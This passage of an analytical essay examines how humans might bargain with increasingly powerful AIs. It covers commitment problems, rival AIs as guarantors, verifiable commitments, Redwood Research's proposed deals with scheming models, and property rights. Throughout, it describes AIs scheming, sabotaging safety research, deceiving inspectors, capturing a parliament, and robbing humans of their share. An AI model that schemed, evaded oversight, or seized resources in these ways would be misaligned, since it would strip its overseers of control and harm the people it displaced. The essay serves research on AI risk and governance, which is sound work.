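- A side can't hand over knowledge or experience. A navy can scrap a battleship in front of witnesses, but AIs would struggle to prove that they had deleted every copy of a better algorithm.
- The same resources may provide both wealth and power. Fearon found that two states could still avoid war in this case, but Chadefaux shows that his result depends on their being equally patient. War becomes possible if the rising side cares less about the future.
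- A concession to one rival weakens a side against its other rivals. A country that slowed its own AIs to reassure its citizens could fall behind a country that didn't.

Forethought considers a looser arrangement in which both sides keep growing at the same rate and retaliate if the other gets ahead. This only works if each side can observe the other's strength and cares about the future, and if no single breach can be decisive. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly to keep both countries vulnerable to retaliation.

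Small violations would add up quickly, though. If the AIs had agreed to double their resources each year but secretly increased them by 110% a year, they would have 63% more than agreed after ten years. Humans also can't double their own numbers or abilities every year. To keep up, they would have to own more and more machines that AIs ran for them, which would help only if those AIs stayed loyal.

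### Institutions instead of promises

In the nineteenth century, Western elites repeatedly gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) explains this as a solution to a commitment problem. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. The rich can offer them money in those years, but will stop paying when the threat passes. If the poor have the vote, they can go on setting taxes after they have lost the ability to revolt.

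Suppose the poor get 10 a year without help and 50 in any year when the rich tax themselves heavily, while a revolution would give them 30 a year for good. If δ is 0.9 and the threat of revolution returns one year in ten, the promised payments are worth the same as a steady 17.6 a year, so the poor revolt. If the threat returns one year in two, the payments are worth 32, and the rich can prevent a revolution without giving up power.

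A frequent threat makes promises more believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they have since corrected the proposition behind this result, so the exact conditions may differ from those in the original paper.

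Humans bargaining with AIs would soon lose the ability to threaten them, perhaps forever. A promise of yearly income would therefore be worth little, and humans should ask for control over something instead. They already run the courts, armies and chip factories, so in practice they would have to insist on keeping control of these.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who said in 1831 that his reform was meant to "prevent the necessity of revolution". But the economist Martin Osborne, in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (2024), argues that they misread Grey's statements and made errors in presenting the evidence. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, as the theory predicts, although the First World War caused a large part of the increase.

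Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the rich can never take the vote back. They argue that people are harder to exclude once they have formed parties, but their own history includes a counterexample. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the next year.

An elite can also leave voting rights in place but make them matter less. In a later paper, *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson show that a group that loses formal power has a reason to invest in other kinds of power, sometimes enough to offset the loss. They call one possible result *captured democracy*, in which elections continue but economic institutions favour the elite. AIs could capture a human parliament by supplying its information, paying for its members' campaigns and running the army meant to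 obey it. The parliament would still meet, but it would have no way to enforce its laws.

### Rival AIs as guarantors

Weak states such as Kuwait have survived because stronger states protected them, and humans might similarly rely on one AI to defend them against another. Unlike human leverage, the protecting AI's strength could keep pace with the other AI's.

Suppose two equally powerful groups of AIs each hold 47% of the world's resources, and humans hold 6%. If one group seized the whole human share, it would have 53% to the other's 47%, so the other would have a strong reason to intervene. But if each group took 3%, they would still be equal and neither would have a reason to object.

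Russia won a series of victories against Turkey in 1769, and Austria and Prussia began to fear its growing power. According to Chadefaux, the three empires avoided a war in 1772 by dividing Polish territory among themselves to restore the balance of power. He considers this an example of successful bargaining over power, which it was for the three empires but not for Poland.

Goldstein suggests building AIs with many different designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to act together. He borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets facing a mob of twenty, who can overpower him only if they coordinate. Humans would be relying on the AIs to stay bad at coordinating, but agents that can inspect each other's code might become much better at it than people are.

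A guarantor would be more reliable if it had its own reasons to want humans to keep their share. It might trade with them, or be weak enough to fear being the next target. A world with many weak AIs would probably be safer for humans than one with two strong ones, because the weak AIs would also benefit from a rule against taking others' resources.

Forethought discusses building a guarantor deliberately. The United States and China could jointly create a military force strong enough to deter them both, controlled by AIs bound to enforce their agreement. Nobody has managed this with human soldiers, because whoever captured such a force would control everything. Jointly designed AIs might be much harder to corrupt than human soldiers. But to enforce a settlement with other AIs this way, people would first have to build an extremely powerful AI they could trust, and they would need the settlement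 because they had failed to do that. They might still find it easier to build an AI that reliably enforced one agreement than one that shared all their goals.

### Commitments inside the AIs

People can't open up their minds to prove that they will keep an agreement, but AIs might be able to do something close to that. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how two AIs could use such commitments when bargaining with each other.

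In the model, each AI eventually commits to a *program*, a procedure that sets what it will demand and what it will do if the talks fail. Before that, it can make partial commitments, such as never accepting less than half. It can also wait, think, or avoid learning what the other side has committed to, so that the other side gains nothing by committing first. Once each AI knows the other's program, the programs bargain. If one demands 50% and the other 70%, both follow their fallback plans, which may mean war.

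Because a program can take the other side's program as an input, it can make conditional commitments. An AI could commit to leaving humans 10% for as long as they didn't build a weapon against it, and to binding any successor it created to the same terms. If humans could verify the commitment, the AI's growing strength would no longer be a reason to distrust it.

But the same ability would help AIs make demands. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Humans who were terrified of war would fit the first case, so the AI should demand everything from them. To avoid this, humans might have to bind themselves too, perhaps by letting an AI they trusted negotiate under fixed instructions.

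AIs may also want a way to revise commitments that turn out to conflict. DiGiovanni mentions a separate layer of code for renegotiation, which would leave the original commitments intact unless certain conditions held. Such a layer could prevent a pointless war, but if carelessly designed, it would give the AIs a legitimate way to renegotiate the human share. Humans would want any revision to require their consent, and some protection against being threatened into giving it.

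DiGiovanni's model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, so it doesn't address whether humans could tell a real commitment from a fake one. To check a commitment, humans would have to find it inside a very large neural network and confirm that nothing else in the network could override it and that the AI hadn't hidden an uncommitted copy of itself elsewhere. They would have the best chance of doing this early, when they could still control the AI's hardware and run whatever tests they liked.

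### Deals made before anyone knows who will be strong

Two sides that don't know which of them will dominate can both gain by agreeing to share, much as homeowners gain by insuring each other against fire. Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining control of 10,000 units of resources, and that the loser would get one unit. If each side values every tenfold increase in resources equally, this gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the resources evenly would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times that amount.

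The same assumptions give the range of human shares that humans and AIs would both prefer to the gamble:

| AIs' chance of ending up dominant | Least that humans would accept | Most that the AIs would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

These figures ignore the damage from a war, so the whole gain comes from both sides' wish to avoid risk. AIs with a 99% chance of winning would give up as much as 9%, while AIs that valued every unit equally would give up only 1%. The gain shrinks fast as the odds become lopsided, so waiting for more information could lose much of it. Forethought calculates that an equal split is possible only if each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

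Signing an agreement early does not by itself make the winner honor it. AIs that had become dominant would no longer need the insurance it gave them, and would rather keep the share they had promised. Forethought accepts this and relies on the enforcement devices already described, perhaps several at once. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that these devices could support a deal between great powers, but is fairly unsure.

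A deal between humans and AIs is also difficult because the AIs most likely to become dominant may not exist yet. Today's AIs could sign an agreement, but they have no authority over later systems with different goals.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to do so. In the 1990s the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Many were short of money and unfamiliar with shares, and sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, which helped a small group of insiders become extremely rich. Humans could make the same mistake by trading a claim on distant galaxies for a few years of cheap medicine.

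Forethought suggests capping how much anyone can sign away, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim, and letting a later and wiser AI cancel deals that were clearly foolish when they were made. These safeguards seem sensible for deals between people, but a right to cancel could be dangerous in a settlement with AIs, because the judge might be one of the AIs that wanted to escape the deal.

Humans and AIs could also make an agreement that lasts only twenty years or so and then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But if AIs are much stronger when the first agreement ends, the next one will reflect that, and both sides will have spent the last few years preparing to renegotiate.

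### Paying AIs while humans are strong

Humans could try to secure good treatment in advance by giving AIs money, computing power or legal protection while humans still have plenty to give. The problem with this as a simple trade is that humans would have to deliver their side first. When the time came for the AIs to treat humans well, they would already have these benefits, and withholding further ones would no longer hurt them. The trade would work only if the AIs valued reciprocity, or wanted a reputation for it with someone who could still affect them.

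*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a deal in the opposite order, in which AIs help first and humans reward them later. A schemer is an AI that hides its real goals and works against its developers when it can. The proposal concerns AIs with at most about a 1% chance of eventually gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI can sabotage safety research, but a more capable successor that doesn't share its goals will probably replace it. The earlier AI could therefore gain by helping humans stop that successor from taking over.

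The AI might reveal that it is misaligned, stop its sabotage and point out security holes. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation charged with serving the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until the world was stable and people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

Suppose humans have a 50% chance of staying in control without the AI's help and a 70% chance with it. If the AI refuses, it has a 1% chance of getting everything. If it helps, it thinks there is a 50% chance that humans who stayed in control would give it the share they promised. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount should accept a promise of about 2.9% of the future, because 0.7 × 0.5 × 2.9% is about 1%. Humans who kept the promise would expect 68% of the future instead of 50%.

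If the AI thought humans were only 10% likely to pay, it would want about 14%, and humans would still gain. But an AI with a 30% chance of taking everything would want 86% even if it thought humans were 50% likely to pay. Humans would do better without that deal, so the opportunity for a deal disappears as the AIs become stronger.

Redwood thinks the main obstacle is that humans may be unable to make a believable promise. AIs aren't legal persons, so they can't sue over a broken contract, and a company can't bind a future government that might confiscate the money. An AI also has reason to doubt that an offer is real, since developers sometimes train models on invented facts and lie to them in tests. If it admits to being misaligned, the company may retrain it. Redwood suggests that companies could promise not to lie in messages carrying a marker that only they can produce, and build a record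 of paying promptly for small favours.

Humans would have trouble trusting the AI too. They can check a security hole quickly, but might need years to find out whether the AI's safety research was its best work. The AI may also behave differently in other conversations, where it might not know about the deal. Redwood proposes describing the deal in the AI's instructions or training it on documents about what it agreed to. A model could also claim to be a schemer to collect the payment, so the foundation would have to pay only for help that made a difference.

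These deals could help humans a great deal, but mostly by making later AIs less likely to become dominant. They wouldn't bind AIs that became dominant anyway. Redwood expects a misaligned AI's prospects to improve drastically once it can do all of a company's AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude had not reached that point in August 2026, so models from around then may have been weak enough for such a deal, but there could be little time left to arrange one.

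### What could survive a very large gap in power

If AIs became so strong that they could defeat humans with almost no losses, any safeguard that humans had to defend would probably fail. The AIs could break the locks on their chips, ignore a parliament's orders, or take a payment held in escrow. A limit on growth could prevent the gap in power from opening, but it would not protect humans if the AIs got past it.

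Using several of these safeguards together would help less than it seems, because they would tend to fail together. If three safeguards each had a 50% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, all three would fail only one time in eight. But an AI clever enough to deceive the inspectors measuring its growth would probably also be clever enough to disable the permit office.

An agreement enforced by rival AIs has a better chance of lasting, because the rivals could be as strong as the AI they were restraining. But they would have to stay roughly equal in strength and keep preferring to protect humans rather than divide the human share between them. Humans would have little influence over either condition by then.

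A commitment inside the AIs doesn't depend on anyone's strength, so it could in principle protect a share of any size, but it would have to survive every time the AIs built a successor. Redwood doubts that an early schemer could reliably pass on its own goals, given that its developers had failed to give it theirs, and a promise might be just as hard to pass on. If each generation had a 99% chance of inheriting the commitment, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred generations. At 99.99% per generation, that chance would rise to about 99%, but nobody yet knows how to measure an AI's reliability that precisely.

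## Whether property law could protect the human share without human leverage

AIs strong enough to defeat humans without losses might still fear each other. AIs that trade, lend and invest need rules about who owns what, and under the rules already in use, humans own a great deal. If robbing humans would weaken those rules for everyone, AIs might leave human property alone out of self-interest. Humans could then keep their share even after losing their leverage.

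### Making trade worth more than war

Salib and Goldstein think law could keep the peace by giving AIs some of the rights that companies have. They begin with a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. A human attack includes shutting down or retraining a misaligned AI, which is what a company would normally do with a faulty product. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Humans leave AIs alone | Humans attack |
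|---|---|---|
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 3,000 each | AIs 0, humans 5,000 |
| **AIs attack** | AIs 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side doesn't attack, attacking gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if it does, attacking gets 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

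A law against deleting AIs might not be enough. Suppose humans obeyed the law but still made AIs work for them, leaving the AIs with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AIs would accept this, since a war would give them only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 2,999 left after giving the AIs the 1,000 they would need, which is less than the 3,000 humans could get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law later, because they would lose whatever it gave the AIs.

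Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to start a war would be useless, since the winner could abolish the courts. But courts could enforce a contract to swap computing time for a vaccine design. In the model, each such trade earns each side 3, far less than the 5,000 an attack would bring. But an attack ends the trading, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than 5,000.

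This calculation ignores discounting, which could make even endless trade worth less than an attack. Salib and Goldstein expect discounting would only raise the number of trades needed. Endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. If δ is 0.99, the total never passes 300. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Hardly anyone is that patient if the trades come once a year, but if they come once a day, an AI could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade. The choice therefore depends on how much trade earns in a year compared with what an attack would seize.

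Even when trade is worth more than an attack, a side that expects to be attacked does better to attack too. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better to trade only when the other's chance of attacking is below 50%. If trade is worth 15,000, that threshold rises to about 91%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant AIs rights before they become dangerous. Humans could make such weak AIs work for nothing, so paying them would be a believable sign that humans preferred trade.

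They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today, and Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could all do useful work and harm each other, so we can learn little from them about a group that has nothing to sell.

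Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would stop working if AIs no longer gained from trade with humans, although comparative advantage might delay this. They also accept that giving AIs rights could make it happen sooner, because an AI could spend its earnings on chips or weapons. So they would ban AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. An AI that broke these rules would pay a penalty based on how much power it had gained, even if it had done no harm yet.

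Fines could deter an AI that owns property, but only if someone were strong enough to collect them. Giving AIs property rights could make a settlement easier to reach and keep, but humans would still rely on what they could sell or destroy.

### Property as a rule AIs need among themselves

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi of Mechanize, the company Barnett started, argues that human property could be safe even after human work had lost all its value. He imagines a future in which AIs do everything useful and humans live on income from land and shares.

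Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and would easily win a civil war. Seizing the property and dividing it equally would give every other American about $3,000. They refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that owners in other states would fear being next, and many would stop working and investing. Even people who felt safe would then find less to buy.

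Assadi thinks AIs with property would reason in the same way. If a group of them took everything humans owned, every other AI would have to consider whether a stronger group might do the same to it. So even AIs that cared nothing for humans and never traded with them would have a reason to object. An AI that owned nothing would have much less to lose, so he wants the law to let AIs own property.

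In the bargaining model, this fear has the same effect as damage in a war. If AIs were certain to win, but robbing humans would alarm other AIs enough to shrink the economy by 5%, they would do better to leave humans any share below 5% than to seize it. Nobody would have to threaten anything, because the damage would come from AIs protecting themselves from other AIs. The size of the damage wouldn't depend on how weak humans had become, so the human share could in principle stay the same even as human leverage disappeared.

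The damage from a seizure is hard to estimate. Assadi's evidence includes War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and took crops from peasants. According to AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But a world war and a civil war must have caused part of the collapse. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every owner in the country, whereas AIs would be robbing a single group.

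A closer comparison, which Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote, is the Portuguese Inquisition. It went after rich merchants of Jewish descent, took everything they owned, and used the money to find more victims. Foreigners who had lent to these merchants couldn't get their money back, so they became reluctant to trade with Portuguese merchants in general. Robbing one group hurt everyone's trade largely because its members owed money to so many other people. If the same is true of AIs, humans would be safer borrowing from AIs and owning businesses jointly with them than living separately on their own land. The Portuguese case is also a warning, since the king and the nobles could do little to stop the Inquisition even though it was ruining the country's trade.

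### Whether AIs could exclude only humans

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs could easily switch to a different rule. This could happen if a single AI became so strong that it could take everything and needed nobody else. In January 2026 he put the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software at 5–10%, partly because AIs improving themselves that quickly would be limited to the chips they already had. METR later found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which makes his estimate look a little low, though a doubling is still far short of an explosive improvement.

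AIs might also reserve property rights for agents that can coordinate far better than humans. Assadi answers that Amazon is much better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. But the ice-cream seller is protected by a government stronger than Amazon. If AIs ran the government, his protection would depend on the AIs wanting the same law for themselves.

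The simplest alternative is a rule that only AIs can own property. Byrnes raised this possibility in the comments on Barnett's proposal. He argued that every AI could gain if they all agreed to wipe out humans and divide what humans owned, and he expected competent AIs to manage such an agreement. It might not need much negotiation, because the line between AIs and biological humans is easy to see and no AI would have to worry about being classed as human by mistake.

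People have managed to take one group's property while keeping other people's property secure. The United States took most Indian land in the nineteenth century while its own citizens went on buying farms and building railways. Assadi replies that removing the Cherokees was a mistake even for the government's own interests, because other Indian nations learned not to trust its offers and the later wars cost more. That may be true, but the people who lost confidence were other Indians. Settlers had little reason to think that the government would take their farms next. Similarly, if AIs robbed some humans, the remaining humans would be terrified, but other AIs might not fear for their own property.

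Assadi also concedes on AXRP that taking part of a group's property can be economically rational, though not necessarily just. His example is Thomas Jefferson's policy of persuading Indian nations to take up modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then pressing them to sell the rest. AIs could treat humans similarly, moving them into efficient towns and buying the rest of their land at a price humans couldn't refuse. Other AIs might not see this as a threat to property.

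Assadi doubts that AIs would choose this line. The world can be divided in many ways, most of which never lead to a war, and future alliances might include both humans and AIs. He thinks AIs would be most likely to unite against humans if humans had enslaved them. After the slaves of Haiti won their freedom, for example, the country's first ruler ordered the killing of the French who remained. Giving AIs rights would remove that grievance, but they could still want human land.

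Byrnes also doubts that AIs would respect property as people do, because most people badly want to fit in with their culture and AIs may not. Assadi counters that hunter-gatherers usually have very weak property rights. A skilled hunter who won't share his kill may be mocked, then exiled, and in some cases murdered. Assadi concludes that secure property comes from the needs of large economies, not from human instinct. But people without an instinct for property may still have an instinct to follow whatever rules they grow up with.

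*Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, an older essay, gives another reason to expect AIs to rob only humans. It responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks humans could live well in an AI economy by owning a lot of it. It points out that farmers took land from nomads by force, and English landowners forcibly enclosed land that villagers had used. In both cases, the new users could get far more out of the land than the old ones. AIs would have the same advantage over humans, but not over each other, because they could share any improvement. So they would have much less to gain from robbing each other, and no reason to fear that robbing humans would lead to that.

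But a large gap in efficiency is also a reason to trade. If a human earns $1,000 a year from a field that would earn an AI $100,000, both would gain from a rent of $50,000. Force becomes tempting mainly when several AIs want the field and bid the rent up to nearly $100,000, because an AI that seized the field would save almost all of that rent. Assadi disputes the essay's other assumption, that AIs would stay about equally efficient.

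### Whether AIs must expect to be surpassed

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the problem with Assadi that AIs that still do useful work could agree to rob anyone who doesn't, and keep trading with each other. Assadi answered by imagining three kinds of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. The A-type AIs are useful today, but newer models will eventually make them obsolete. They will then, like humans, have savings and nothing to sell, so they should oppose any rule that allows this kind of robbery.

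AIs' fear of having their own wealth seized next would protect a small human share much better than a large one. If AIs hold 98% of all wealth and humans 2%, seizing and dividing the human share would make each AI about 2% richer. An AI should therefore refuse to take part if doing so would raise its own chance of later losing everything by more than two percentage points. If humans held half of all wealth, dividing their share would double each AI's wealth, and an AI should refuse only if the added risk was above 50 percentage points.

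Property law also protects humans better if AI progress is fast. An AI that expects to be obsolete in five years has an urgent reason to care about the rights of the obsolete. One that expects to stay useful for a century, and discounts the future by 5% a year, would give a loss at the end of that century less than 1% of its full weight. If old AIs could upgrade themselves to match new ones, they might never expect to become obsolete. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan replied that engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas the human brain didn't evolve to be.

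Assadi doesn't think every AI has to fear being surpassed for property law to protect humans. Suppose the best possible AIs do 60% of the world's work and weaker ones do the rest. If the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages to make up for the risk of being robbed too. Filan objected that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap models for simple work. Under this proposal, protecting humans still requires leverage over the strongest AIs, but weaker AIs could hold it instead of humans.

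Filan's most awkward example was pigs. Humans who expect AIs to surpass them should, by the same logic, stop killing pigs in case AIs follow their example, but few have done so. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs would know from the start that stronger AIs were coming. He added that animals don't respect each other's lives, so there is no shared rule to break. Filan thought vegetarians were more common among people who work on AI risk than among the general public, but still a minority. That is some evidence that expecting to be surpassed does little to change behaviour, although people may reasonably doubt that being kinder to pigs would make AIs treat humans better.

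Even if robbery were a bad idea for every AI, one of them might try it anyway. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that the first theft would make others more likely. If the AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one stole would be 39% with 100 AIs and 92% with 500. Assadi shared this worry, but thought AIs might police each other, since they would all suffer if the thefts spread.

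Assadi estimated that giving AIs property rights would roughly halve the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement, from perhaps 10–20% to 5–10%. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or one tightly coordinated group, quickly outgrows everyone else.

### How humans could lose their share without theft

Assadi told AXRP that AIs would eventually control most property whatever humans did, because they would earn more than humans and invest what they earned. Perfect property law would stop AIs from taking what humans owned, but human wealth could still become a smaller and smaller part of the total.

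Suppose humans start with 95 units of wealth and AIs with 5. Human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 20%, and nobody steals anything:

| Years | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 155 | 31 | 83% |
| 20 | 252 | 192 | 57% |
| 30 | 411 | 1,187 | 26% |
| 40 | 669 | 7,349 | 8% |
| 50 | 1,089 | 45,502 | 2% |

After fifty years humans are more than eleven times as rich as they were, and they own about 2% of everything.

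Humans' wealth doesn't have to grow more slowly just because they are human, since they could buy the same stocks as AIs. With every investment returning 20% a year, human wealth would grow by 5% a year if people spent three quarters of that income. If they spent only a tenth, it would grow by 18% a year, and they would still own 89% of all wealth after fifty years. But AIs would also have wages to invest. If those wages raised the growth of AI wealth to 30% a year, humans who spent only a tenth of their income would own about 13% after fifty years.

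These totals also don't show who owns what. Most people live mainly on wages, and property law protects only people who have property. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2025 paper by economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who note a consensus that capital and labour complement each other, so more machines tend to make workers more valuable. That has held in economies where machines couldn't do everything. If AIs could do any job for less than it costs to keep a person alive, people without property would have no income unless somebody gave them one, even if nobody broke the law.

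People with property could still struggle to buy land and energy. In the example, total wealth grows about 466-fold in fifty years. If land prices rose at the same rate, all human wealth would buy only about a fortieth as much land as it could at the start. People who already owned enough land to live on wouldn't have to pay the higher prices, but their property taxes could rise. A plot worth $100,000 today would be worth about $46.6 million, and a 1% property tax would come to about $466,000 a year. Owners who couldn't pay the tax would have to sell their land to an AI that could afford it.

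AIs might well set such taxes. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments rarely impose ruinous taxes on immigrants or foreign companies, even though neither can usually vote, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Humans who lived on rents and did no work would provide few such benefits. For protection, they would have to rely on AI landowners who disliked the tax as much as they did, and most of those AIs could pay it.

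Humans could slow the decline in their share by owning part of the AIs. Under Assadi's proposal nobody could own an AI outright, so Filan asked why a company would pay to build one. Assadi expects companies to build AIs that want to hand over their wages, but would also accept a compromise in which the company keeps a stake in each AI's earnings. If humans had a permanent claim to 10% of all AI income, their income from that claim would grow as fast as AI income did.

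But AIs would also be more tempted to abolish a larger claim. Ending a 10% claim would raise their income by about 11%, so an AI would defend it only if abolition added more than ten percentage points to its own risk of losing everything. AIs that would leave a 2% human share alone, for fear that their own property would be taken next, might still vote to end a 10% share.
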